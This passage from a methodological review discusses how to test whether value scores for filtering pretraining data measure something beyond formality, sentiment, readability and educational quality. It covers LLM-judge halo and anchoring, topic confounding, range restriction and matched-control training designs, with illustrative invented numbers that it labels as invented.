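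Formality classifiers do well on sentences like those they were trained on and badly elsewhere. Kang and Hovy (2019), in *Style is NOT a single variable*, trained several models on GYAFC, and the better ones reached an F1 of 89% to 90% on its test set. They then had people label 500 other texts, half of them tweets, for 15 styles. F1 for formality was only 34% to 37% on these texts. People could also answer "neutral", which may explain part of the drop, but they had the same option for sentiment, and F1 there fell only from about 97% to between 80% and 85%. The annotators also agreed less about formality than about sentiment (0.48 against 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement).

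Most web pages look even less like Yahoo Answers than those texts did, so a weak correlation between a value score and such a classifier's output on them might be due to the classifier's errors. The older formula that counts parts of speech would be a useful second scorer because it doesn't depend on training data from one site.

Some constitutions would count politeness as a value, and a politeness score seems the most likely value score to overlap with formality. *TyDiP* (2022) compared predicted politeness within pairs of informal and formal sentences in four languages. The results suggested that politeness may depend on a sentence's content as well as its style. A sentence can be formal and rude, such as "I regret to inform you that your work is worthless", or informal and polite, such as "Hey, thanks so much, you saved my day".

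There is less evidence on toxicity. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey, places offensive language at the negative extreme of a spectrum of formality and politeness. This implies that formality and toxicity are negatively correlated, at least when abuse takes the form of swearing. But the survey also notes that language can belittle people without slurs, and a formality score would miss that kind of abuse, including the courteous racist essay.

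No known study reports a correlation between formality scores and educational-quality ratings either. The correlation is probably positive, because the FineWeb-Edu rubric gives a point for a clear and consistent style. A value scorer built on a language model could pick up a similar preference. *Value Entanglement* (2026) collected separate human ratings of how moral actions are and how grammatical sentences are, and reports that some language models conflate different kinds of good. A scorer with that fault might give a kind act a lower score because its description has spelling mistakes.

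If a value score partly measured formality, filtering on it might remove more of what less educated people write, whatever values they express. Kang and Hovy applied their classifiers to a million tweets and looked at which predicted styles went together. Formal writing went with a predicted master's degree, and informal writing with a predicted high-school education. But the classifiers predicted education poorly, and the paper warns readers against misleading interpretations of the predictions, so the association may not be real.

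Formality also overlaps with emotion. *Frustrated, Polite, or Formal* (Chhaya, Chawla and colleagues, 2018) modeled frustration in emails using features that included measures of emotion. The same features predicted formality and politeness about as well as existing methods. *A Review of Text Style Transfer using Deep Learning* (2021) cites evidence that frustrated people write less politely and formally. An angry complaint about an injustice is therefore likely to score low on formality, politeness and sentiment, even if its author is defending someone else.

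### Sentiment

A document can be negative in tone but good in its values, like a grieving report that condemns a massacre, or cheerful but bad in its values, like a post recruiting for the group that carried it out. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, list a milder example of the first kind under the moral foundation of care: "My heart breaks seeing children separated from families at the border." A sentiment classifier would probably score it as negative.

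How closely a value label follows sentiment depends on what the label records. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus has 35,108 tweets, with separate labels for the virtue and the vice in each foundation, such as care and harm. A tweet that condemns harm can be labelled "harm". In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) keep the two labels separate but note that other researchers have merged them.

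The choice can move the correlation with sentiment from one extreme to the other. In an invented set of 200 tweets, 50 warmly praise a kind act (sentiment +1), 50 angrily condemn a cruel one (−1), and 100 neutrally describe the weather (0).

| How the label treats a tweet | Praise | Condemnation | Weather | Correlation with sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue or vice | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1.00 |
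| Any moral content | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Good values | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

The zero correlations with sentiment are misleading, because both of the lower rows correlate at 1.00 with the strength of sentiment, ignoring its sign. A value scorer that gave higher scores to documents with stronger sentiment, whether positive or negative, would look independent of sentiment in an ordinary correlation. Any comparison should therefore include the strength of sentiment as well as its direction.

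A document score built on lists of positive and negative moral words would be a poor value score, because an article against cruelty uses many of the words on the negative list. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) uses such lists for a purpose they suit, tracking how people's moral attitudes to a concept change. It identifies whether the concept is morally relevant and then whether people view it positively or negatively.

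Negative emotions also differ in how politely people express them. Bothe (2021), in *Polite Emotional Dialogue Acts for Conversational Analysis in Daily Dialog Data*, ran a politeness classifier on everyday conversations and found that angry and disgusted remarks were more likely to be impolite, while happy and sad ones were more likely to be polite. A value score that included civility might therefore fall with anger but not with sadness, and a single scale from negative to positive would not show that difference.

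On the same million tweets, Kang and Hovy report an association score of 0.58 between positive sentiment and politeness, and 0.63 between negative sentiment and impoliteness. The mismatched pairs scored about 0.2. The calculation also involved a distance measure, so squaring these scores would not give the shared variance, as it would with ordinary correlation coefficients. The same model also predicted both sentiment and politeness. Still, the scores suggest that a rubric with a rule about courtesy would bring some sentiment into the value score.

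Only a few studies have looked at whether sentiment or emotion helps to predict value labels. In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) had five people label 50 comments from a Dutch survey on energy policy for sentiment, emotion, argument, topic and 20 groups of values based on Schwartz's theory. They then had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model predict which values each person would see in a comment. Given only the comment, the model averaged an F1 of 0.217. Adding that person's sentiment label gave 0.218, and adding the emotion label gave 0.219.

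Prompts that also included the person's labels for nine similar comments gave these averages across the five people:

| Labels in the prompt | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.217 |
| Sentiment | 0.230 |
| Emotion | 0.248 |
| Argument | 0.240 |
| Topic | 0.219 |
| All four | 0.351 |

Dobrinoiu and colleagues conclude that no single kind of label improved on the baseline, but that all four kinds together did. This counts against the idea that value labels are mostly sentiment. But the five annotators agreed hardly more than expected by chance on either values (Fleiss' kappa of 0.014) or emotions (0.004). With such inconsistent labels and only 50 comments, the researchers could have missed even a strong relation between emotion and values.

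In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) used far more text, with 74,231 sentences from news articles and political manifestos labeled for Schwartz's 19 values. They trained DeBERTa, a mid-sized language model, to predict the labels. Its F1, averaged over the 19 values, was 0.315. Adding word counts from LIWC-22, a dictionary of psychological categories that includes emotions, raised F1 to 0.320, a difference small enough that it could be random variation between training runs. Lowering the probability threshold for assigning a label had raised F1 by 0.033.

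Models trained to detect whether a sentence expressed any value at all reached an F1 of about 0.73 from text alone, and adding an emotion dictionary and the two preceding sentences did not improve it. That score is not far above the 0.67 that a program would get by answering "yes" every time, since about 51% of the test sentences express a value.

Emotion and values may still be related despite these results. DeBERTa had the full sentence, so it could already use the sentence's tone, and the dictionaries may have added no new information. About 86% of the sentences were machine translations, which may have made the dictionaries less effective. Measuring the overlap would require predicting the value labels from sentiment and emotion scores alone. No known publication reports a coefficient from such a test.

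Using word lists to measure both values and style or sentiment would exaggerate the overlap between them. *Investigating Moral Foundations from Web Trending Topics* (Tshimula, 2021) correlated word-based moral-foundation scores with LIWC features, which also come from word lists, in tweets that included 857,294 about coronavirus lockdowns. A word like "hurt" could raise both a harm score and a negative-emotion score, so the two would correlate partly because they count the same word.

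Language models might also confuse strong feeling with moral content. Skorski and Landowska describe an angry comment about a therapist who had broken a patient's confidence. No human annotator found moral content in it, but Claude Sonnet 4 marked all five moral foundations. The annotators were surely wrong, since the comment uses the word "immoral", and an independent expert sided with the models in most of a selection of such disputes. But marking loyalty, authority and sanctity as well looks excessive. A researcher could rewrite the comment calmly, keeping the accusation, and see how many of the five labels remained.

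### A regression on all three scores

A researcher could measure the combined overlap by predicting the value score from the other three:

value = b₀ + b₁ × grade + b₂ × formality + b₃ × sentiment + b₄ × |sentiment| + residual

R², or variance explained, is the share of the variation in value scores that the prediction accounts for. The fourth term represents the strength of sentiment. No one is known to have run this regression on web documents. Longpre and colleagues had readability and sentiment scores for C4 and the Pile, but no formality or value scores. Yeste and Rosso's experiments come closest, but they tested how much emotion adds to predictions made from the text, not how well it predicts values on its own.

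The three scores have to go into the same regression because they overlap. In an invented example where sentiment strength has no effect, the value score correlates at 0.20 with grade, 0.30 with formality and 0.30 with sentiment. The squares of these correlations add up to 22%. But if grade and formality correlate at 0.60, and formality and sentiment at 0.10, R² is only 17%, because grade and formality partly predict the same variation in the value score.

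Random error in the value score also lowers R². If the score's reliability is 0.65, even a perfect prediction of its reliable part would explain only 65% of the variance, so the 17% would be about a quarter of what could be explained. The limit may be much lower for human ratings. If two people's ratings correlated at 0.20, a prediction of their shared judgment could explain at most 20% of the variance in one person's ratings, or 60% in the average of six people's. Epstein and colleagues had a median of six raters per post, but their data would be a poor choice for this regression. Before collecting ratings, they had GPT-4o remove more than a third of the posts as hard to understand, which narrowed the range of readability.

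Some of the apparent error in value labels may be consistent differences between annotators. Ren and colleagues raised the average F1 for predicting individual moral labels from 62.6% to 72.8% by letting the model learn each annotator's habits. If one annotator marks any angry tweet as moral and another doesn't, a regression on their average would hide the difference. Separate regressions for each annotator would show whose labels follow sentiment.

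A high R² would be strong evidence that the value score adds little to the readability, formality and sentiment scores, provided the researcher fitted the regression on some documents and tested it on others. A low R² could mean that the value score measures something else, but it could also mean that the formality classifier doesn't work on web pages, or that the value score follows topic or length. To find out which, the researcher can read the documents with the largest residuals, where the value score differs most from the regression's prediction.

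The profane account of a rescue should have a large positive residual, and the racist essay a large negative one. If most of the documents with the largest residuals resemble these, the scorer is measuring values. If most are lists, spam and garbled pages, the unexplained variance is mostly error. Documents with large residuals are more likely to have been scored wrongly, so a second value scorer should rate them before anyone reads them. Only those where both scores depart from the prediction in the same direction are worth reading closely. Readers should not know whether the value score was above or below the prediction, or they may find the values they expect.

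## What can make two scores look more alike or more distinct than they are?

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) compared ten filters that developers have used on pretraining text. One is a quality filter that favors pages whose wording is easy to predict for a language model trained on Wikipedia. Another is a language filter that estimates how likely a page is to be in English. Despite their different purposes, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 across 50 topics when each score was averaged by topic. The Wikipedia-based score correlated at only 0.38 with a classifier that had also learned from Wikipedia what good text looks like. A value score and a comparison score could likewise correlate strongly even if they were designed to measure different things, or weakly even if they were designed to measure similar things.

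### Halo

A model may score a page higher on both values and educational quality because the page seems good overall. This halo effect is hard to distinguish from a real relation between the two attributes.

For the audit reported in *LLM Judges as Raters*, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting any data. Twelve language models then graded 977 Brazilian student essays on five competencies, three times each. The models' raw scores on the five competencies correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, but good writers tend to be good at several things, so this alone is not evidence of halo. To separate the two, Sunkavalli fitted a Rasch model, which predicts each score from the essay, the judge and the competency. Apart from a small term for repeated scoring, it is

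log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = essay quality − judge severity − competency difficulty − τₖ

where Pₖ is the probability that the judge gives level k, and τₖ is the extra difficulty of reaching that level. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. A judge that likes an essay more than the model predicts will have positive residuals on several competencies at once. Residual halo is the average correlation among these residuals. Its mean was 0.264, with judges ranging from 0.15 to 0.49.

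That figure leaves out any preference the judges share. The Rasch model estimates one quality level for each essay from everyone's scores, so if all 12 judges favored polished prose, polished essays would get higher quality estimates. Residual halo mainly reflects how each judge's impressions differ from the others'.

The language models showed less halo than people when both graded the same American essays on the same traits. The models had appeared to show more in an earlier comparison with people's pooled figure of 0.148, but the people had graded American essays with a different rubric.

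| Essay set | Residual halo, language models | Residual halo, two trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli treats this second comparison as replacing the first and concludes that there is no credible evidence that the models show more halo than trained raters. The question is still open, partly because the statistic is so sensitive to the analysis. The same people's figures were between 0 and 0.26 when the analysis included only people, probably because each of two raters supplies half the evidence about an essay's quality, so much of a rater's personal impression counts as quality. Residual halo therefore can't be compared across studies. The result also means that replacing a language model with a person won't remove halo if that person rates both attributes.

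### Rating attributes together or separately

Asking for several ratings in one answer probably makes halo worse, because the model can see its earlier scores when it writes the later ones. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024), GPT-4 rated news summaries on four qualities in a single output. Its ratings of coherence (how well the sentences fit together) and consistency (whether the summary matches the article) correlated at 0.979, while experts' ratings correlated at 0.315. Some of that gap arises because the experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency, which left little variation to correlate with coherence. Order also mattered, as GPT-3.5's coherence ratings matched the experts' best when coherence came first (Kendall's tau of 0.400) and less well when it came third (0.359) or fourth (0.368).

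Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, where four judges rated chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Most pairs of criteria had an average rank correlation above 0.93 across the judges.

One remedy is to score each attribute in a separate call to the model. In a follow-up to the essay audit, this cut the median residual halo of six inexpensive judges from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six. Feuer and colleagues found that separate ratings changed chatbots' scores a great deal but not their ranking, and concluded that joint scoring did not cause the problems they had found. The two results are compatible, because a ranking of chatbots depends on averages over many answers and could stay the same even if the criteria became much less correlated within individual answers. The essay result is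 more relevant to document scores because it concerns individual texts, though neither study used web pages.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) notes that judging each criterion in a separate call multiplies the number of requests but raises the cost far less.

A researcher could measure the effect of an earlier score directly by making that score random. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which the answers stay fixed and some prompts include an invented earlier score, always below the acceptance threshold. The paper concludes that earlier scores compromise a judge's independence. For document scores, the prompt for a value rating could include a random educational-quality score. Any correlation between the random score and the value rating would come entirely from anchoring.

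Giving each criterion its own prompt doesn't ensure that a model will score them separately. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) defined 11 aspects of text quality, then damaged texts in 18 ways, each aimed at a particular aspect. The models still seemed to confuse the criteria. A value scorer might similarly give a page a lower rating because its paragraphs were out of order.

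### Shared scorers and labels

Two scores can share errors even without halo, for example when a provider updates its model halfway through a project. In the essay audit, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points out of 1,000, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores. If the older version scored half of a corpus for both value and educational quality, and the update lowered both scores by that much for the other half, two otherwise unrelated scores would correlate at about 0.12.

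Sharing a scorer doesn't always produce high correlations. For *CuraWeb*, an English web corpus of 2 trillion tokens, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate 500,000 documents on nine qualities, then trained one small model to give all nine scores at once. Writing and coherence correlated at 0.69, but writing and practical helpfulness at only 0.01. Educational value correlated at 0.17 with writing and 0.25 with knowledge. Li and colleagues describe the scores as highly independent, which is fair for helpfulness but not for writing and coherence. Strong halo would have raised all of these correlations, so the 0.01 is good evidence that halo was weak for at least that pair, unless well-written pages really are less helpful.

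Using a different model for one of the scores reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Rao and Callison-Burch compared ordinary language-model judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. In the cases where a decision model was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time for one decision model and 86.5% for the other. Independent errors would have matched about half the time. The pattern held whether the language models judged criteria one at a time or together.

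Models from the same family are even less independent. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that judges disagree 2.17 times more across model families than within them, after adjusting for how each judge uses the scale. A study with several models should therefore count families as well as models.

### Surface form

Two scores can correlate even when their rubrics have nothing in common if both are higher for longer or more formatted text. Chen and colleagues tested how much surface form explains the labels used to validate judges. Their simple models predicted which of two answers to a question was labeled as better, using only features such as length, punctuation, formatting, short character sequences and hedging words.

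| Label set | Correct predictions from surface form |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |

In four of the five sets, surface features predicted the labels with 55% to 67% accuracy. Guessing would get 50%, so these features account for only a modest part of the labels. The range leaves out the fifth set, HelpSteer2, because it rates answers individually. Surface form did barely better than chance on that set.

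RewardBench tried to keep length from predicting the preferred answer by limiting how long preferred answers could be, but as a result, choosing the shorter answer was right for 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench does better because it presents each pair in three different styles. The rewriting tests described earlier could use the same design, with three versions of every page.

Chen and colleagues also found that judges often failed to respond to changes in content. Seven judges rated whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. On average, they kept the same verdict after 94.5% of edits that changed only the wording or layout, but they changed it after only 31.9% of edits that made a claim too broad or too strong. Removing a hedge changed the verdict 21% of the time. Value judgments may be easier, but a value scorer could also give steady scores across styles and still miss a single sentence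 that makes a story dishonest.

A shared preference for familiar wording can also make two scores look more alike. Stureborg and colleagues measured how predictable each summary was to GPT-3 and found that GPT-4 favored predictable text more than the experts did. If a value scorer and an educational-quality scorer both do this, their scores will rise together on predictable text.

### Topic and genre

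*AboutMe* has the best evidence on how a website's topic relates to its filter scores. Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million websites with a page describing their creator, such as "about us". They sorted these descriptions into 50 topics and ran another page from each site through the filters. They then used regression to predict how nine of the filters scored these pages, based on topic, world region, page length, whether the country was mainly English-speaking, and whether the site belonged to a person or an organization.

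Topic often had larger effects than the other variables, especially on the quality classifiers. On a classifier trained to favor pages that Reddit users had linked to, news and media sites scored 0.77 standard deviations above art and gallery sites, and cleaning and repair services scored 0.39 below art and gallery sites. Doubling a page's length also raised its score by 0.14 standard deviations on a classifier that favored Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages.

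But all the variables together explained only 3.6% to 12.4% of the variance in the five quality scores. That limits how much correlation they can create. If they explain shares R₁² and R₂² of two scores, then

contribution to the correlation ≤ √(R₁² × R₂²)

If topic and the other variables explain 12.4% of the variance in each of two scores, they can contribute at most 0.12 to the correlation between the scores. If they explained 40% of the variance in a value score, they could contribute up to 0.22 to its correlation with a quality score for which they explain 12.4%. These limits are probably too low for topic, because Lucy and colleagues took each site's topic from one page and its filter scores from another.

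Two scores can look more alike than they are when both vary with topic. Suppose a corpus is half health advice and half celebrity gossip. Within each topic, both scores have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.10. If health pages average two points higher on both scores, the correlation over the whole corpus is 0.55. The usual remedy is to subtract each topic's average from both scores and correlate what is left, which gives 0.10 here.

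Differences between topics can also hide a correlation between two scores. If the correlation within each topic were 0.50, but health pages averaged 1.4 points higher on educational quality and 1.4 points lower on values than other pages, the overall correlation would be about zero.

Lucy and colleagues' results show why it is worth comparing pages within topics. Their filters removed organizations' pages more often than individuals' pages, partly because organizations run most online shops, whose pages score badly. Topic explained only part of the difference, because nearly all the filters still removed organizations' pages more often among pages on the same topic.

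The same method works for genre, with a separate correlation each for fiction, news and forum posts.

The within-topic correlation is better evidence about what the scores measure, but a study should still report the overall correlation because it is closer to what a developer would see. For example, if a value filter and an educational filter both remove gossip sites, the value filter adds little there, even if the two scores are unrelated within each topic.

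### Noisy scores and different cut-offs

Random error makes scores look more distinct than they are, and the correction for unreliability described earlier can partly undo this. The error is often in the comparison score rather than the value score. People's scores, for example, are noisy enough that even a perfect judge couldn't match them closely. In the essay audit, the language models' scores correlated with people's at only 0.47 to 0.56 on the Brazilian essays. On the American essays, which two people had graded, the best models' scores correlated with one person's at 0.51 to 0.69, while the two people's scores correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.77.

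Raters agree less on some attributes than on others. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), people rated sentences for sentiment and toxicity, and their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity. A value score could therefore look more distinct from toxicity than from sentiment just because toxicity ratings contain more error. The gap in agreement may be larger on real pages, because a language model wrote the study's sentences at varying levels of toxicity, and raters agree more easily when the differences are large.

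An overall value score can also differ from other scores because it departs from its own rubric. Feuer and colleagues predicted each judge's overall verdict from its ratings on the five criteria. The ratings left 26% of the variance unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B in its worst setting. This unexplained variance would lower the correlation with any comparison score, but it would be wrong to interpret it as a measure of values.

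Differences in severity don't affect correlations, but they affect which documents a filter removes. The harshest and most lenient judges in the essay audit differed by an average of 219 points out of 1,000, although both correlated with human scores about equally well. Two value scorers that rank pages identically could remove very different numbers of pages at the same cut-off, and they might seem to disagree about values if a study measured only the overlap between the pages they removed.

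### Scores piled up at one value

Most web pages are harmless, so safety and toxicity scores cluster near zero and cannot correlate highly with a score that has a different distribution. Suppose a toxicity filter flags 1% of pages and a value filter flags 10%, including every page the toxicity filter flags. The two sets of flags correlate at only 0.30.

In *AboutMe*, two of the four language filters gave more than 90% of pages similar scores. The regression explained only about 1% of the variance in these two filters' scores, compared with 6% and 17.5% for the other two. Yet the four filters' average scores by topic had a mean correlation of 0.87, so these two still reflected much the same differences between topics as the others.

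Language-model judges can also cluster their scores at a few values, which limits the benefit of a finer scale. When Stureborg and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for ratings from 1 to 100, most fell between 70 and 100, and 90 and 95 were especially common.

Scores bunched at one end of the scale can also raise a correlation. *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?* (2025), which used GPT-4o to rate prompts on 21 properties, ignored correlations between properties that both averaged below 5 out of 10, because low scores can falsely suggest a relation. Junk pages could have this effect on document scores. Suppose 800 of 1,000 pages are menus and spam that get 0 for both value and educational quality. The other 200 average 3 on both scores, with a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation between the two. The correlation over all 1,000 pages is 0.88. The rank correlation is even higher,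 about 0.98, because the main difference in rank is between junk and everything else.

### Samples that have already passed a filter

Removing the junk first solves that problem but can create the opposite one, range restriction. Range restriction is the narrow spread of scores that lowered *Edu-QuRating*'s correlations with the FineWeb-Edu score. In this invented corpus of 12 pages, each extra point of educational quality goes, on average, with one extra point of value.

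| Educational quality | Value scores of the two pages |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 5 |
| 1 | 2 and 6 |
| 2 | 3 and 7 |
| 3 | 4 and 8 |
| 4 | 5 and 9 |
| 5 | 6 and 10 |

The correlation between the two scores is 0.65 over all 12 pages, 0.38 among the six pages that score 3 or more on educational quality, and 0.24 among the four that score 4 or more. The shared variance falls from 42% to 6%, although the relation between the scores is the same throughout.

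The slope is still one in all three samples, meaning that value rises by one point for each point of educational quality, so a study of filtered text should report the slope as well as the correlation.

The slope doesn't help if the filter selected for both attributes. For example, if a general quality filter keeps only pages whose two scores add up to at least 11, four pages remain, and their correlation is −0.05. A page with a low value score could pass only if its educational score was high, and vice versa, which cancels the original relation. The standard correction for range restriction doesn't apply either, because it assumes that pages were selected on only one of the two scores.

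Real filters often combine attributes in this way. Li and colleagues scored their documents, then dropped any that fell below a threshold on writing, coherence, completeness or safety, which reduced the corpus from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. The correlation between safety and writing could be much lower in the finished corpus than in the original crawl.

### Scorers that read only the beginning

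Many small classifiers read only the first 512 tokens of a page, or roughly 400 English words. Suppose every page has 2,048 tokens, and the value ratings of any two quarters of a page correlate at 0.50. A scorer that reads the first quarter and one that averages all four would correlate at √((1 + 3 × 0.50) / 4) = 0.79, even if they agreed perfectly about every passage.

Truncating documents may affect value scores more than educational-quality scores. A lesson is usually recognizable from its first paragraph, but a story about a girl who breaks a window may not reveal whether she admits it until the last paragraph. If both scorers stop at 512 tokens, truncation could instead make the correlation too high, because both would respond to the same menu or cookie notice at the top of the page.

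### What a study should report

A single correlation can't distinguish these cases, but a second one, from a comparison that changes only one thing, often can.

| Change to the study | If the correlation falls | If it rises |
|---|---|---|
| Separate calls instead of one | Halo or anchoring | — |
| Scorers from different model families | Shared scorer | — |
| Pages rewritten in one style | Surface form | Style had hidden a relation |
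| Pages compared within topics | Topic | Topic had hidden a relation |
| Junk pages removed | Shared zeros | Junk had hidden a relation |
| Raw crawl instead of filtered text | Junk pages | Range restriction |
| Whole pages instead of openings | Shared openings | Scorers had missed later text |

Readers also need to know how reliable each score is, since a correlation may fall just because the replacement scorer is noisier. That was a risk in the safety-classifier audit described earlier, where most of the flagged pages were false alarms. For each score, the study should give the model version, the prompt, the scale and the share of pages at each level. The scale matters because its numbering may affect the ratings. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points when the seven-point scale ran from −3 to 3, probably because they treated zero as neutral.

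Chen and colleagues recommend reporting how each label was produced and how well a model given only the text's surface form can predict it. They also suggest repeating the prediction with shuffled labels to show what chance would produce. For value scores, the most useful release would be a table with one row per page, listing every score and its scorer along with the page's topic, length and filtering history. Other researchers could then run several of these comparisons without rescoring the pages.

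## Does value filtering add anything to the filters already in use?

A developer who already filters for educational quality and toxicity might have three reasons to add a value filter. The value score could carry information that the existing scores lack, the filter could keep different documents, and training on them could produce a different model. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the next.

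For example, a value score might correctly rank the honesty story above the chemistry lesson, which a safety score can't do. But if both documents score well above the cut-off, the filter keeps both regardless of their ranking. Even when a filter changes which documents are kept, it may not change the model as intended, as happened in an Anthropic experiment described below.

### Does the score carry new information?

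Incremental validity is what a score adds to the prediction of an outcome once other scores are known. Suppose people carefully rate a sample of documents for values (h), and a researcher predicts their average rating from an educational-quality score (e) and a value score (v). The share of variance that the two scores explain together is

R² = (rₕₑ² + rₕᵥ² − 2 rₕₑ rₕᵥ rₑᵥ) / (1 − rₑᵥ²)

where each r is the correlation between the two measures in its subscript.

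In an invented example, the educational-quality score correlates at 0.50 with the human ratings and at 0.60 with the value score. Alone, it explains 25% of the variance in the human ratings. If the value score correlates at 0.60 with the human ratings, the two scores together explain 39%, so the value score adds 14 percentage points. If it correlates at 0.30, it adds nothing, because 0.30 (0.50 × 0.60) is the correlation expected if the value score were related to the human ratings only through educational quality.

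A value score that correlates even more weakly with the human ratings can appear to help. At a correlation of 0.10, the explained variance rises to 31%, but the value score's weight becomes negative, so among equally educational documents, those with higher value scores would get lower human ratings. A study should therefore report the sign of the weight as well as the gain in explained variance.

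Random error in the educational-quality score can also make a value score seem to add information when it doesn't. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths over 120 summer days. The two correlate at 0.49 because both rise in hot weather. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which have a reliability of only 0.40, leaves it at 0.33. Ice cream sales then seem to predict deaths beyond the effect of heat only because the ratings measure heat poorly.

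Larger samples make this worse because they make the correlation left behind by the noisy control easier to detect. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated the actual false-positive rate of a test meant to have a rate of 5%. With 30,000 observations and underlying correlations of only 0.20, the rate was 25% when the measures had a reliability of 0.80, and 76% when their reliability was 0.40. A study of web documents could easily include millions, so a statistically significant gain would mean very little.

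The 14-point gain in the invented example assumed that the educational-quality score had no random error. If it does have some, an error-free version would explain more of the human ratings and leave less for the value score to add:

| Reliability of the educational-quality score | Explained by error-free educational quality | With the value score added | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 25% | 39% | 14 points |
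| 0.7 | 36% | 42% | 6 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | None |

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which account for measurement error when estimating how the underlying attributes are related. A cruder check is to replace the value score with a second educational-quality score from a different model. If the second score raises the explained variance just as much, the gain from the value score is not evidence that it measures something different. A developer who only wants to predict the human ratings could still use the value score, because two noisy measures of the same attribute predict better than one.

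### Does the filter keep different documents?

Suppose an educational filter and a value filter each keep 200 of the same 1,000 documents, and 120 documents pass both. Two unrelated filters would share about 40. The Jaccard index, which is the number of documents that pass both filters divided by the number that pass at least one, is 120/280, or 0.43. If the scores are normally distributed, an overlap of 120 implies a correlation of about 0.75. The correlation of 0.60 in the earlier example would give an overlap of about 99.

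The two filters each keep 200 documents, 120 of which are the same. If the 80 that only the value filter keeps have an average human value rating of 4 out of 5, and the 80 that only the educational filter keeps have an average of 3, the average ratings of the two full sets differ by only 0.4. Training on these sets might produce very similar models, even though the value filter chose better documents where the two filters disagreed.

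Scorer error may also explain some of the disagreement. If two independent value scorers with the same rubric shared only 130 of their 200 documents, an overlap of 120 with the educational filter would be weak evidence of a difference.

A developer would probably keep the educational filter and add the value filter to it. In this example, that would remove 80 documents that had passed the educational filter and leave 120. To find out whether removing those 80 helps, the developer would have to compare the result with that of removing 80 other documents that are just as educational.

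### The matched-control training run

A matched-control training run makes that comparison. The control model learns from data that equals the value-filtered data on the comparison scores, but that nobody selected for values. A researcher could set it up as follows:

1. Score every document for values and on all six comparison scores, and record its topic, genre and length.
2. Pair documents that match on everything except the value score.
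3. Put the higher-value document of each pair in one training set and the lower-value document in another. For a third set, the control, choose one document from each pair by coin flip.
4. Train a model on each set with the same settings, and repeat with several random seeds.
5. Test the models' values with questions and judges that are independent of the value scorer, and test their general abilities too.

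The coin-flip set makes it possible to tell whether good documents improved the model or bad ones made it worse, which the other two sets alone could not show.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) uses much of this design for a different purpose. Its researchers grouped documents by source and length, sorted each group by how hard an earlier version of the model found them to predict, and paired neighbors. They then randomly chose one document from each pair for training. Random assignment also balances unmeasured attributes. A value experiment can't randomly assign documents to its high-value and low-value sets, because the value score determines each document's set. If high-value documents tend to be more cheerful, for example, the sets will differ in sentiment unless the researcher matches on it.

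Matching on a noisy score causes the same problem as controlling for one. Two documents with the same educational-quality score may differ in actual quality, and the one with the higher value score will tend to be better if value and quality are positively correlated. Averaging scores from several educational-quality scorers would reduce the problem, and another scorer, not used for matching, could test whether the sets are equal in quality.

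A simpler control deletes the same amount of data at random. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses this control for data used to fine-tune existing models. It reports that a filter based on predictions of how the data would change a model's behavior often reduced misalignment on a multiple-choice test, but that results were mixed when compared with random deletion. A comparison with unfiltered data alone is therefore weak evidence of a filter's benefit.

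Matching is easier when a language model writes the documents. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) generated stories about AI characters who show psychological skills described in a constitution, such as setting boundaries. The control stories describe an AI's working process and exclude moral dilemmas, safety incidents and AI ethics. Both sets had to score at least 8 out of 10 on the same two scales, one of which was quality. This controls well for quality and format, but the two sets still differ in subject matter.

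A filter's name also doesn't reliably indicate how it changes a model. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that filters selecting web pages similar to a small high-quality set improved performance on tasks but did not necessarily make the model better at predicting the high-quality text itself. A value filter could likewise raise test scores by removing junk while leaving the model's values unchanged.

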